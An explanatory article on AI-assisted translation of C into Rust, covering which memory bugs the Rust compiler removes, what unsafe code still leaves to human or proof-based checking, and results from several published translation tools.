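# AI translation of C-style code into Rust: which memory bugs it removes and what still has to be checked

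## What the Rust compiler checks and what unsafe code leaves unchecked

C is a programming language from the 1970s in which the programmer manages memory by hand. Much of the world's basic software, including operating systems, web browsers and the software in vehicles, is still written in C or relatives such as C++. Rust is a newer language for the same kind of work. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects most code that could misuse memory. Large language models can now translate C programs into Rust, and they have also translated Bun, a large JavaScript runtime written in the C-like language Zig. The motive is mostly security. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* (Hong and Ryu, 2025) reports that memory bugs cause about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities.

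People dispute whether translation delivers that security, because Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe` and do a few things there that the compiler does not check. *AdaTrans* (2026), a paper on one AI translator, states the objection bluntly, saying that one unsafe block is enough to undermine the compiler's guarantee. The argument that translation cannot remove memory bugs by itself is that translations contain unsafe code, the compiler cannot fully check that code, and therefore people must. This argument could fail if a translator left no unsafe code, or if a tool other than the compiler could do the checking instead of people.

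### Memory bugs and undefined behaviour

A memory bug is a fault in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. This short C function has several:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char *name = malloc(8);   /* ask for 8 bytes */
    strcpy(name, input);      /* overflow if input is too long */
    free(name);               /* give the memory back */
    printf("%s\n", name);     /* use after free */
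    free(name);               /* double free */
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies the whole text, whatever the size of the destination. An eight-letter name needs nine bytes, including one to mark the end, so it already spills into adjacent memory, which is a buffer overflow. The `printf` line then reads memory that the program has freed, a use-after-free, by which time another part of the program may have stored something else there. The last line frees the same memory again, a double free, which can corrupt the records of which memory is in use.

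C compilers accept this function, perhaps with a warning. Its faults are undefined behaviour, meaning that the language doesn't specify what the compiled program will do. The program may still do what the programmer intended, which is why such bugs survive testing. Dan Wallach (2026), of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed in a keynote how an attacker can exploit one. His example is a C password check with an eight-byte buffer for the typed password and a variable that records success. A long enough input runs past the end of the buffer into that variable, and the program accepts a wrong password. Even the correct password, which is eight characters long, overflows the buffer by one byte, because C ends strings with an extra zero byte. Google's Gemini model translated the program into Rust, storing the password in a string that grows to fit and removing the variable.

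### What the compiler checks

Safe Rust is the part of the language in which the compiler enforces every rule of memory access, either during compilation or by adding checks that run with the program. Most of this enforcement follows from ownership. Every value has exactly one owner, and *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) explains that the compiler inserts the code that frees the memory at the end of the owner's scope. Because programmers don't write the call to `free`, they can't free the same memory twice by mistake.

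Other code can borrow a value through a reference without owning it. At any moment, a value may have many references that only read it or a single one that can change it, but not both. The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces this rule, also tracks how long each reference stays in use, called its lifetime, so that no reference outlives its value. References cannot be null, and the compiler rejects code that might read a variable before giving it a value.

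Hong and Ryu give the example of a C function that receives a pointer to a fraction and rounds it down to an integer, after which the caller changes the fraction. If someone adds a `free` at the end of the function, the C compiler accepts the code and the caller writes to freed memory. In safe Rust the function takes a reference, which does not allow it to free the fraction. A programmer who wants the function to free the fraction must make it take ownership, and then the caller's later change to the fraction no longer compiles.

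Rust can make some checks only while the program runs. A slice, Rust's view of a row of elements, includes both an address and a length, and the program compares an index with that length before using it. If the index is too large, the program panics, meaning it stops in an orderly way without touching neighbouring memory.

Safe Rust code can still be incorrect. The Rust Project counts deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and sudden aborts as safe. When code is translated into Rust, a memory bug in the original can become a crash. According to *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026), the more advanced translation techniques reduce unsafe memory use but frequently introduce new risks of panics, among other problems.

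### What an unsafe block permits

The compiler's caution has a cost. No algorithm can sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe, so the Rust compiler errs on the side of refusal and turns away some programs that are in fact fine. Other programs must talk to hardware or to C libraries about which the compiler knows nothing. Unsafe Rust exists for these cases. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* chapter, the usual introduction, has five extra operations. The fuller and more current list, in the Rust Project's *Unsafety* chapter of the Rust Reference, has eight:

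- dereferencing a raw pointer, that is, using the memory at a C-like address that comes with no guarantee of pointing anywhere valid;
- calling a function marked `unsafe`;
- reading or writing a global variable that can change, or certain variables that foreign code defines;
- reading a field of a union, a type that keeps different kinds of value in the same bytes;
- implementing an unsafe trait, which amounts to vouching that a type has some property the compiler cannot confirm, such as being safe to share between threads;
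- declaring functions that live in another language;
- applying an unsafe attribute, for example the one that fixes the name under which C code finds a Rust function;
- calling a function that needs special processor instructions from one that does not declare them.

The compiler still checks everything else. According to the Rust Book, the borrow checker examines every reference inside an unsafe block, contrary to the common belief, repeated in *AdaTrans*, that unsafe blocks bypass it. Klabnik's *You can't turn off the borrow checker in Rust* demonstrates this with two conflicting references inside an unsafe block, which the compiler rejects just as it would outside one. The belief is partly right, though, because the borrow checker doesn't track raw pointers, so it has little to check in code that uses them throughout.

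On a function, `unsafe` means that the caller must meet conditions the compiler will not check, called a safety contract. On a block, it means that the programmer asserts that the contracts of everything inside hold. The Rust Project's *The unsafe keyword* chapter treats these uses as two halves of one proof. The programmer may establish that a contract holds in various ways, such as testing the condition at run time just before the block, relying on a property that a data structure always maintains, or requiring the enclosing function's own caller to meet the condition.

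### One function in three translations

Consider a C function that adds up an array, which it receives as an address and a count:

```c
int sum_ints(const int *data, size_t len) {
    int total = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        total += data[i];
    return total;
}
```

Version (a) follows the C line by line and keeps the raw pointer:

```rust
unsafe fn sum_ints(data: *const i32, len: usize) -> i32 {
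    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < len {
        total += unsafe { *data.add(i) };   // safety contract
        i += 1;
    }
    total
}
```

Version (b) takes a slice:

```rust
fn sum(data: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    for x in data {
        total += x;
    }
    total
}
```

Version (c) is a wrapper that lets C code call version (b) under the old name:

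```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum_ints(data: *const i32, len: usize) -> i32 {
    if data.is_null() {
        return 0;
    }
    let slice = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(data, len) };   // safety contract
    sum(slice)
}
```

In version (a), the contract applies to the line that reads `*data.add(i)`. For every `i` below `len`, the address must be aligned, lie inside one live allocation and hold an initialised integer. If a caller passes a `len` of 100 for an array of ten, version (a) reads past the end, just as the C did. The translation is still an improvement, because a total too large for 32 bits is undefined behaviour in C, while in Rust it wraps round or panics, depending on the build settings.

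Version (b) has no such line. A slice stores its length with its address, and safe code cannot make a slice longer than the memory it refers to.

In (c) the contract has moved to the call of `from_raw_parts`, the standard function that joins an address and a count into a slice. According to the Rust Project's *Function from_raw_parts* page, the pointer must be non-null and aligned, the elements must all lie in a single allocation with valid contents, nothing may change them while the slice is in use, and their total size has an upper limit. The non-null condition is stricter than anything in the C. An empty array at a null address is harmless in the original because the loop never runs, and C++ containers may supply one. Passing the same null address to `from_raw_parts` is undefined behaviour, so without its `is_null` test, version (c) would contain a bug that the C function did not have.

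Rust's rules on references can cause a similar problem. A C function may validly receive the same address twice, once to read from and once to write to. If a Rust wrapper turns these into a shared reference and a mutable reference, it breaks the rule that a mutable reference must be the only reference in use to that memory.

The contract in (c) is needed as long as C code still calls the function. C passes an address and a number. The wrapper can test whether the address is null or misaligned, but it has no reliable way to find out how many integers are stored there, so it must rely on the C caller to pass the right number. This boundary between the languages is called the foreign function interface, or FFI. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe an Intel translator they built to keep unsafe code out of the translated core. A compiler setting forbids unsafe code there,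 and wrappers like (c) connect the core to whatever C remains. Once the whole program is in Rust, the tool can delete the wrappers, but this breaks compatibility with any outside C program that used the library. A library with thousands of users may have to keep that compatibility, and then the contracts remain permanently.

Checking that unsafe code meets its conditions is today mostly left to the person who writes it, with a reviewer to confirm their judgement. Google's *Dereferencing Raw Pointers* notes that the Android style guide requires a comment on each unsafe block explaining how the code meets its conditions. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust require much the same, plus a clean run under Miri, a tool that executes Rust code in an interpreter and reports undefined behaviour on the paths it runs. The rules for unsafe code are also unfinished. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered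 undefined* chapter warns that its list is incomplete and that no formal model of unsafe Rust exists. One of the Rust Project's goals, *Normative Documentation for Sound unsafe Rust*, says that one of the main guides describes itself as incomplete and that another is "largely abandoned".

### Sound interfaces, and faults that surface elsewhere

A function or type can contain unsafe code and still have a sound interface, meaning that no safe code can cause undefined behaviour by using it. The Rust Book's example is `split_at_mut`, which splits one mutable slice into two. The borrow checker rejects a direct implementation in safe Rust because it takes two mutable references to the same slice, and the checker cannot verify that the halves do not overlap. The standard library therefore checks that the split point lies within the slice, then uses raw pointers in an unsafe block. This check ensures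 that the unsafe operations' requirements are met for every caller, so the function doesn't need to be marked `unsafe`.

Version (c) is different because its safety depends on the caller, so its signature is marked `unsafe`. If a translator removed `unsafe` from the signature but kept the `unsafe` block inside, the code would still compile. The interface would be unsound, however, because safe Rust could then call the function with an invented address and a count of ten thousand.

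A fault can also lie outside the unsafe block. The Rust Project's *Working with Unsafe* chapter has a function that tests whether an index is less than an array's length and, if so, reads the element in an unsafe block without a further check. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" edits only safe code, but the function can then read one element past the end.

Jung (2016), in *The Scope of Unsafe*, takes this further with `Vec`, Rust's growable array. A `Vec` holds a raw pointer, a capacity and a length, and its unsafe code relies on the length being correct. Jung adds a method, `evil`, that only increases the length by two. It contains no unsafe code and compiles. Bounds checks then compare each index with the wrong length, so an ordinary read of the last element, perhaps in a distant part of the program, returns memory that was never initialized. Jung blames `evil`, since the fix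 is to delete it and leave the unsafe code unchanged. The Rust Book's assurance that any memory error must be within an unsafe block is therefore too simple, at least as guidance on where to look.

Privacy limits how much code a reviewer has to read. Code outside the module that defines `Vec` cannot touch its private fields, so a reviewer checking `Vec`'s unsafe code can stop after reading that module. Translation papers often report the share of lines inside unsafe blocks, but this understates how much code needs review, because the safe code in the same module has to be read too. In the worst case, a line-by-line translation of C structs that leaves every field public, a reviewer may have to read the whole program. When the interfaces are sound, checking a single unsafe block in a large program requires reading only one module, which is a much smaller problem than the objection in *AdaTrans*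 suggests. Expert reviewers still miss bugs. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports bugs in Rust's standard library that let purely safe code trigger undefined behaviour.

Undefined behaviour in one part of a program can affect the rest, so in a partly translated program, an overflow in the remaining C can corrupt data that the Rust code handles correctly.

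### Ways of translating, and what they are for

The number of contracts a translation leaves depends a good deal on the method. C2Rust, the best-known rule-based translator, rewrites C syntax into matching Rust syntax and produces code like version (a). Every C pointer becomes a raw pointer, and *ENCRUST* (2026) calls the output "wholly unsafe". *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) presents this code as only a first step, since it passes its tests but still needs rewriting into safe Rust. That rewriting is difficult because safe Rust requires information that isn't explicit in C code. For example, a C pointer doesn't specify whether the code using it should free the memory or only read it. Hong and Ryu describe program analyses that infer this information and replace one unsafe feature at a time.

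A language model can directly produce something like version (b) by guessing what the C programmer meant. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, distinguish a single query, a conversation in which a script returns compiler errors and failed tests to the model, and an agent that runs the compiler and tests itself and plans its own next step. Their agent left 2% of its lines inside unsafe blocks on a benchmark that required no C interface. On another, which required the translated library to offer C callers the same functions as before, they report a range of 14% to 66% and attribute most of the remaining unsafe code to that requirement. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks contain different programs. Also, 66% seems more than thin wrappers like (c) would need, so some raw pointers probably remained in code well behind the C interface.

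DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to translate C at scale. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, it aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer and to fix memory safety vulnerabilities in C programs by "eliminating the entire class". Taken literally, this requires every safety contract to hold, including those at the C boundary. In DARPA's announcement of the programme, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), Wallach described chatbot translations as often very good, "but not always". Work began in June 2025.

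*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), calls for a non-profit organisation with about $100 million to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, with security and Rust experts reviewing the output as a final check. IFP says translation is now good enough that human review time is the main bottleneck, but it gives no measurements for this. Reviewers would also check whether the new code behaves like the old and whether Rust programmers can maintain it, so even a translation with no unsafe code would need some of their time.

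## Theory: what a compiler can and cannot decide about memory safety

Rice's theorem limits how much of the work of reviewing unsafe blocks a better compiler could take over. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns questions about what a program computes, as opposed to how its text reads. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, a compiler can always determine whether a program contains a loop, but no compiler can always determine whether a program ever returns zero.

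### A program that goes wrong only if another one halts

Strictly, Rice's theorem is about a program's results, and a bad memory access need not change the result. The same limit holds for memory bugs, though, by a short argument. Take any program P and any input x, and write this:

```c
int main(void) {
    int a[1];
    run(P, x);     /* imitate P on input x, with no memory bug */
    a[5] = 0;      /* write past the end of the array */
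    return 0;
}
```

Here `run` is an interpreter that executes P on x without causing memory errors of its own. If P halts, the program reaches the next line and writes outside its array. If P runs forever, the program never reaches that line and has no memory bug. A checker that could always determine whether this program has a memory bug could therefore determine whether P halts on x, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P and x.

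So no checker can always finish, reject every faulty program and accept every correct one. Compiler warnings for C and most bug-finding tools miss some faulty programs. A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a program with the fault it looks for, must fail to accept some correct programs, even with unlimited time. A tool could eventually find every memory bug by trying all inputs for longer and longer, but it could not confirm that every correct program is correct, because for programs like the one above that would mean confirming that P never halts.

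Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could check every state a machine can be in. In practice, even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2466 states, which is too many to check.

Language designers can get around the limit by accepting only programs in a form that is easy to check. Rust's ownership and borrowing rules mostly work this way, since they concern which references the source code creates and where it uses them. Rust uses run-time checks for what cannot be determined from the source code, such as whether an index lies within a slice.

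None of this forces a translator to leave unsafe code behind, because safe Rust can express any computation. A translator could even keep the C program's whole memory in one big Rust array and replace each pointer with an index into it. The translated program's memory accesses would then need no unsafe code and have no undefined behaviour. But an overflow would still overwrite whatever sat next to the buffer in the array, and the attack on Wallach's password check would still work. A safe translation is only much use if it also recovers which bytes belong to which object and which code may access them.

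### Two halves of one array

The borrow checker finishes and aims to be sound, so it has to reject some correct programs. This is a small one:

```rust
let mut a = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6];
let left = &mut a[0..3];
let right = &mut a[3..6];    // error: second mutable borrow of `a`
left[0] = right[0];
```

The two references cover different elements, so the program is harmless, but the borrow checker treats each as a borrow of the whole array and rejects the second. A more precise checker could compare the two bounds, 3 and 3. But programs also compute their ranges from user input or other programs' results, and no checker that always finishes can decide every case. Rust's developers have been working on a successor to the current borrow checker, called Polonius, which accepts more programs but will still reject some correct ones.

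The standard library's answer is `split_at_mut`, mentioned earlier as an example of a sound interface. With `let (left, right) = a.split_at_mut(3);` the same code compiles. Simplified to integers, the function looks like this:

```rust
fn split_at_mut(s: &mut [i32], mid: usize) -> (&mut [i32], &mut [i32]) {
    let len = s.len();
    let p = s.as_mut_ptr();
    assert!(mid <= len);
    unsafe {
        (from_raw_parts_mut(p, mid),
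         from_raw_parts_mut(p.add(mid), len - mid))
    }
}
```

The unsafe block meets its safety contract for three reasons. The left half covers positions 0 up to `mid` and the right half covers `mid` up to `len`, so they do not overlap. Both lie inside the original slice because the assertion ensures that `mid` is at most `len`. The function's signature ties both halves to the borrow of the original slice, so the borrow checker stops the caller from using that slice while either half is in use.

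The compiler checks only the last of these steps. If a programmer types `len` instead of `len - mid` in the final line, the function still compiles. Splitting a six-element array at position 3 then gives a right half that covers positions 3 to 8, which is three elements past the end of the array, and safe code can read and write that extra memory. A test that checks only the first element of each half would pass.

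### What C code does not record

Translation adds a difficulty that has little to do with how good the checker is. Rust's rules apply to facts that a C program does not write down. Take this declaration:

```c
char *lookup(struct table *t, char *key);
```

The function's signature doesn't show how many characters `key` points to. It also doesn't show who owns the returned text. The caller may have to free it, or the table may keep it, in which case the pointer may become invalid the next time someone adds an entry. Nor does the signature show whether `key` may point into the table's own memory, which matters if the function moves entries while it searches. C programmers put these facts in comments or manuals, or remember them.

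A Rust signature has to commit itself. One possible version is

```rust
fn lookup<'a>(t: &'a Table, key: &str) -> Option<&'a str>
```

which gives `key` a length and makes both arguments read-only. The result may be absent, and otherwise it belongs to the table, so that the borrow checker will refuse any ordinary change to the table while someone is still using it. Another version returns a fresh copy that the caller owns. If the C program stores the result somewhere and then changes the table, the copying version will compile and the borrowing one won't.

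The choice between them depends on the callers, so a translator has to analyse the whole program. As before, no algorithm can always decide whether one caller will use a pointer after another has freed it, so the translator must approximate. Published methods differ in what they do when the analysis gives no answer. Some use a language model's guess, while others keep a raw pointer, ask the programmer, or rely on a run-time check.

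### Keeping raw pointers

Emre, Boyland and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*, measured the effect of falling back to raw pointers. Their tool, Laertes, doesn't use a language model. It starts from C2Rust's output and optimistically rewrites each pointer it can handle as a safe reference. It then runs the Rust compiler, uses the errors to find the wrong rewrites, and corrects them, in many cases by restoring the raw pointer. It repeats this until the program compiles.

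Laertes could handle only about 11% of the pointers in its test programs. The rest were raw for other reasons, such as pointer arithmetic, a cast between types or a call to an outside C function. To see how far the method could go if all those problems were solved, the researchers replaced each such operation with a stand-in. For example, `arr + i` became an expression that evaluates `i`, discards it and returns `arr`. The altered programs no longer do anything useful, but the same pointers still flow to the same places, which is what matters to the borrow checker. Laertes then made 987 of the 8,537 pointers in 14 programs safe, or 12%.

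This happened because Laertes gives two pointers the same type when C code assigns one to the other, so one pointer that has to stay raw makes every pointer connected to it raw as well. In tmux, a terminal program and the largest in the set, four such pointers are enough to make 85% of its 4,635 pointers unsafe. The researchers limited the spread by converting a reference into a raw pointer only where it passes into unsafe code, which brought the total to 21%. A looser version reached 24% but could introduce undefined behaviour, because a reference and a raw pointer to the same data might be in use at the same time.

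The figures apply to a method that converts pointers without changing the program's design. The study excludes the changes a programmer would probably make first, such as swapping a C library for a Rust one, putting a lock around a global variable, or reorganising the code around ownership. A language model can attempt all of these, so 21% is not an upper limit for AI translation. The figure does suggest that a model which keeps the C program's data structures will leave many raw pointers, however good it is at Rust.

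### Asking the programmer

*Scylla* (Fromherz and Protzenko, 2024) also translates without a language model, but it produces only safe Rust and stops with an error when it can't. The programmer then edits the C until it translates, and can check each edit with the project's existing tests. The tool accepts C that processes data in a regular way. It excludes `goto`, casts between integers and pointers, bitfields, and unions without a tag to show which kind of value they hold.

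Within that subset, the translator turns every C pointer into a slice by default, and pointer arithmetic into splitting. In one example, a 32-byte array holds a large number in four pieces, and the C code creates pointers to offsets 0, 16, 8 and 24, in that order. Nothing in the C code specifies that each pointer is meant to cover eight bytes. The translator splits the array at 0, the right-hand part at 16, the piece before offset 16 at 8, and the last piece at 24 minus 16. It keeps a tree of the splits to track which slice holds each C pointer's data. This assumes that the pieces don't overlap. If they do, the translator reports an error where it can detect the overlap, and otherwise the Rust program panics when it runs.

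Fromherz and Protzenko applied this to five existing codebases, including cryptographic code from Microsoft and 14,018 lines of a verified cryptography library. They estimate that the changes took no more than a few days per project. In FrodoKEM, Microsoft's implementation of an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, they changed 5.5% of 1,451 lines. The Rust mostly ran about as fast as the C, taking between 35% less time and 22% more. The translation also exposed undefined behaviour in the C code of FrodoKEM and the compression library bzip2.

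The compiler checks that the translated code is memory-safe, but the researchers relied on tests they ported by hand to check that it behaves like the original C. Safe code can still behave differently, as one of their examples shows. In C, `y = x` can make `y` a second name for an array, so a change through `y` also appears in `x`. The Rust version may have to copy the array, and then the change no longer appears in `x`. Scylla avoids this by rejecting any later use of `x`. None of FrodoKEM's versions of AES, a standard cipher, fit the subset, so the researchers left AES in C and called it through the foreign function interface.

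### Deferring to run-time checks

Wrong choices in a translation do the most damage in the interface, because every caller depends on it. *&INATOR* (Chen, Coughlin and Bond, 2026) presents a tool that chooses only the Rust types of a program's structs, global variables and function signatures, and leaves the function bodies to a person, a language model or another tool. It turns Rust's typing and borrowing rules, and the requirement to preserve the C program's behaviour, into logical constraints for a solver. An interface counts as correct if some implementation in safe Rust could use it and behave like the C program.

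They argue that such an interface always exists because Rust has a type that can stand in for any C pointer, `Rc<RefCell<T>>`, which combines two standard library types. `Rc` lets a value have several owners and frees it when the last owner goes away. `RefCell` checks the borrowing rules while the program runs, so a forbidden second borrow causes a panic instead of a compiler error. Using `Rc<RefCell<T>>` everywhere would be slow and make panics more likely, so the tool looks for the types with the least run-time overhead that still satisfy the constraints. For a C function that takes an `int *` and overwrites the integer, it picks a plain mutable reference.

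The researchers checked the interfaces for six programs of 41 to 346 lines by writing safe Rust implementations by hand to fit each one. They found all six interfaces correct and could not simplify any of them. "Correct" here allows an implementation to panic on a borrowing conflict that the C program did not have, or to leak memory when values own one another in a circle. They did not check the interfaces for their three larger programs, and the solver took about seven hours on a 3,656-line program. The tool doesn't yet support function pointers, unions or programs with several threads.

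This result means that the C the tool supports can, in theory, be translated into Rust without any unsafe code. That counts against the strongest argument for manual checking, which is that a translation can't avoid unsafe code. The remaining concerns are speed, panics, effort, and the places where a program interacts with hardware or other languages.

### What "it compiles" is evidence of

The optimistic case for AI translation relies heavily on compiler feedback, with a model revising its Rust until the errors stop. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's principal designers, makes this case in general terms in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026). He argues that the type system keeps AI agents on track, and quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI to the effect that Rust code that compiles is approximately correct. In Matsakis's experience, tests are not enough, because an agent may pass several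 and then fail the next in a way that shows it had misunderstood the task.

Tratt (2026) observes in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* that AI often writes good individual functions but struggles where it needs to understand the whole program. Memory safety is a property of the whole program, and the borrow checker establishes it by checking each function against the signatures of the functions it calls. A model working on one function therefore gets precise errors about consequences elsewhere that it might otherwise have missed, which is a good reason to expect AI translation into Rust to work. When the compiler accepts safe code, its memory-safety check covers every input, which no number of tests can do.

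The compiler gives much less feedback about memory safety inside an unsafe block. It accepts `from_raw_parts_mut(p.add(mid), len)` as readily as the correct version, which uses the length `len - mid`, so a loop that stops when the code compiles can stop at either. An expert who relied only on the compiler would do no better than a weak model, and a strong model that gets the block right does so through its own reasoning, without help from the loop.

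Compiler feedback can even make a translation less safe, because wrapping code in `unsafe` and switching to raw pointers is often the quickest way to get rid of a borrowing error. In the extreme case, Laertes's loop is certain to end only because it can always fall back on the original program, with all its raw pointers and bugs. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* describes a subtler case in the output of C2SaferRust, a tool that uses language models to clean up C2Rust's code. One cleaned-up function no longer had `unsafe` in its signature but still called `CStr::from_ptr`, which reads memory from a raw address until it meets a zero byte, so callers could no longer see the risk. An earlier tool was reported to make over 95% of functions safe, but Emre and colleagues object that it had largely moved `unsafe` from signatures into function bodies.

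Brockman's claim is therefore much stronger for a project that forbids unsafe code than for one that permits it. With a ban, a model that cannot satisfy the borrow checker fails visibly. Experiments are needed to find out how often models satisfy it. In the same essay, Matsakis writes that type systems are not enough either, because they can rule out kinds of bug without establishing that a program does what its author wanted.

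### RustBelt's theorem

Even a program with no unsafe blocks of its own depends on the many in the standard library. RustBelt (2018), by Ralf Jung, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Robbert Krebbers and Derek Dreyer, is the best-known justification for trusting such programs. It is a proof about a simplified model of Rust, checked with the proof assistant Coq, and it has three parts.

For each type, RustBelt first defines in logic what a value must satisfy to have that type. For a growable array, this would include the condition that the stored length matches the number of initialised elements. It then proves that each of the model's typing rules preserves these definitions, so safe code that passes the checks cannot break them. Finally, it shows that a program whose parts all respect the definitions never reaches undefined behaviour. The second step doesn't cover a library that uses unsafe code, so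 someone has to prove separately that the library's functions respect the definitions for every argument of the right type. Once that proof exists, the library can be combined with any safe code and any other proved library without a new proof for the combination.

Jung and colleagues supplied such proofs for several standard types, including `Rc`, `RefCell` and the locks that threads use to take turns. In the process, they found that Rust wrongly let threads share the object that represents a held lock in cases where this could cause a data race, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it.

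For translation, the theorem means that a program's memory safety can be established by checking each module that contains unsafe code separately, but it gives no guarantee if any of those modules is unsound. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes a recurring fault in which unsafe code relies on a user's own implementation being correct. This violates RustBelt's condition, because safe code may supply a wrong implementation and a sound library must remain memory-safe when that happens. RustBelt's model also omits parts of the language, including most of the rules about when references and raw pointers may overlap, which Jung and others treated in later work.

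The theorem also covers only Rust's rules, not the compiler that enforces them. The Rust compiler has bugs that let safe code cause undefined behaviour, and the Rust Project keeps a public list of them with dozens of open entries. The best known dates from 2015 and concerns nested references. It lets a few lines of safe code treat a reference to a short-lived value as valid for the whole run of the program, which allows a use-after-free without `unsafe`. In 2024 a demonstration library called cve-rs used it to produce several kinds of memory bug in safe code. The entry was still open in 2025, when Rust's developers expected a rewrite of part of the compiler's type checking to make a fix practical. The code that triggers the bug is contrived, and a programmer is unlikely to write it by accident.

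### Unprovable in general, provable in particular

Undecidability rules out a single method that decides safety for every program, but people can still prove that particular programs are safe. The argument for `split_at_mut` took a few sentences. Even the program that misbehaves only if P halts is easy to classify as safe or unsafe for most choices of P, such as one that counts to ten and stops. In any proof system there are safe programs with no proof of safety, but programmers usually have a reason for thinking their code is safe, and a correct reason can usually be turned into a proof.

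Checking a finished proof is also far easier than finding one, because a proof checker goes through the steps one at a time and always finishes. A model can therefore search for a proof and try again whenever the checker rejects one, much as it can with the Rust compiler. But an accepted proof about an unsafe block confirms that the block meets its contract, whereas the compiler can accept an unsafe block that breaks its contract. Rice's theorem doesn't require the proof to come from a person, so the claim that people must check what the compiler can't depends on present tools and costs, and could stop being true.

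In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Matsakis grants that agents are good at proving things, but asks who writes the propositions they prove and whether the proofs are worth the time they take. Writing the proposition is easier for memory safety than for most requirements, since "this program has no undefined behaviour" is the same proposition for every program. However, the Rust Project has yet to finish defining undefined behaviour for unsafe code, and someone has to choose a contract for each unsafe function. If outside C code calls a translated library, a proof can show only that the Rust is safe as long as those callers keep to the contract.

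## Experiments with AI translators: how much unsafe code remains

Before language models could translate whole programs, the main automatic way to convert C to Rust was C2Rust, a tool from the companies Galois and Immunant. It follows the C so closely that its output normally behaves the same but is nearly all unsafe. *ENCRUST* reports results for seven programs from GNU coreutils, the basic Unix commands for handling files and text. C2Rust translated their 65,117 lines of C into Rust that passed every test but had 50,668 unsafe lines.

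Translating C literally can produce Rust that compiles but doesn't work correctly. In SPHINCS+, a digital signature program, one C file declares the function `randombytes` as returning nothing and another declares it as returning an integer. C2Rust copied both declarations, and the resulting Rust compiled but failed all 128 test cases that Schesch and Ernst ran.

### Finishing the job by hand: rav1d

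In the rav1d project, people finished C2Rust's output by hand to make a Rust version of dav1d, a widely used decoder for the AV1 video format. Browsers decode video from strangers, and Crane (2024), in *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder*, calls memory bugs in such code disastrous and common. According to InfoQ (2024), dav1d has about 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 lines of assembly, and Immunant's engineers had to choose between porting it step by step and converting all the C at once. Prossimo, the memory-safety project that commissioned the work, describes in *A Safer High Performance AV1 Decoder* how they converted all the C with C2Rust, then rewrote the unsafe Rust by hand while keeping the tests passing.

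*$20,000 rav1d AV1 Decoder Performance Bounty* (Aas, 2025) reports that work on rav1d began in March 2023 and was "basically complete" by September 2024. The decoder passes the same tests as dav1d but runs about 5% slower, and the $20,000 bounty was for closing that gap. Prossimo described the code as memory safe in July 2024, which is too strong if the claim covers the assembly. The Rust compiler cannot check assembly, so every call to it depends on a safety contract. A later fork replaced 160,000 lines of hand-written assembly with safe Rust, according to docs.rs' *rav1d-safe 0.5.7*.

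Skilled people needed about eighteen months for 50,000 lines of C. Immunant also tried to automate the clean-up with rules. Larson reports that this made one small module of the web server lighttpd fully safe and another partly safe, but converted little of the whole program.

### Rewriting the output piece by piece

In *C2SAFERRUST*, Nitin, Krishna and colleagues (2025) use a language model to clean up C2Rust's output. Their tool, C2SaferRust, splits that output into pieces of at most 150 lines and processes each function before the functions that call it, because a function that calls an unsafe function needs an unsafe block of its own. When a piece is a whole function, the model also sees every place that calls it, so it can change the parameter types and the calls together. When a piece is part of a long function, the model must not change the variables that pass into and out of it.

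The tool inserts the rewritten piece, compiles the program and runs its tests. It returns any errors to the model, and after five failed attempts it restores the unsafe original, so the program always passes its tests. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the tool removed 23% of the unsafe lines in the seven coreutils programs, for less than a dollar per program.

The tests run only 314 of the 1,210 functions in these programs. Unsafe lines fell by 13% in those functions, which implies a drop of about 36% in the functions that no test runs. A likely reason is that a rewrite of an untested function only has to compile. The tested functions may also be harder to rewrite. Either way, the larger reduction came in code that the tests did not check for correctness.

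### Two stages, and two functions for one

*SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates C in two stages, first getting the behaviour right and then making the code safe. In the first stage, a model translates each type, global variable and function into Rust that keeps the C interface and may use unsafe code freely. Because the interface is unchanged, the tool can link each new function into the remaining C program and run the tests. In the second stage, the model rewrites each piece in safe Rust, with hints from an analysis of which pointers own their memory. The rewritten functions no longer fit the C interface, so the model also writes a short specification of how C values correspond to Rust ones. The tool uses this to generate adapter code, then runs the same tests again.

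With GPT-4o, SACTOR completed both stages for 159 of 200 short programs, and none of those 159 translations contained unsafe code. Larger programs were much harder to translate. The researchers chose 50 projects that use only features SACTOR supports from CRUST-Bench, a collection of C repositories with hand-written Rust interfaces and tests. The first stage succeeded for 32 of them, and the second for 8 of those 32. On libogg, a multimedia library of about 2,000 lines, the second stage succeeded for 53% of functions with GPT-4o and 78% with GPT-5, so the results depend partly on the model.

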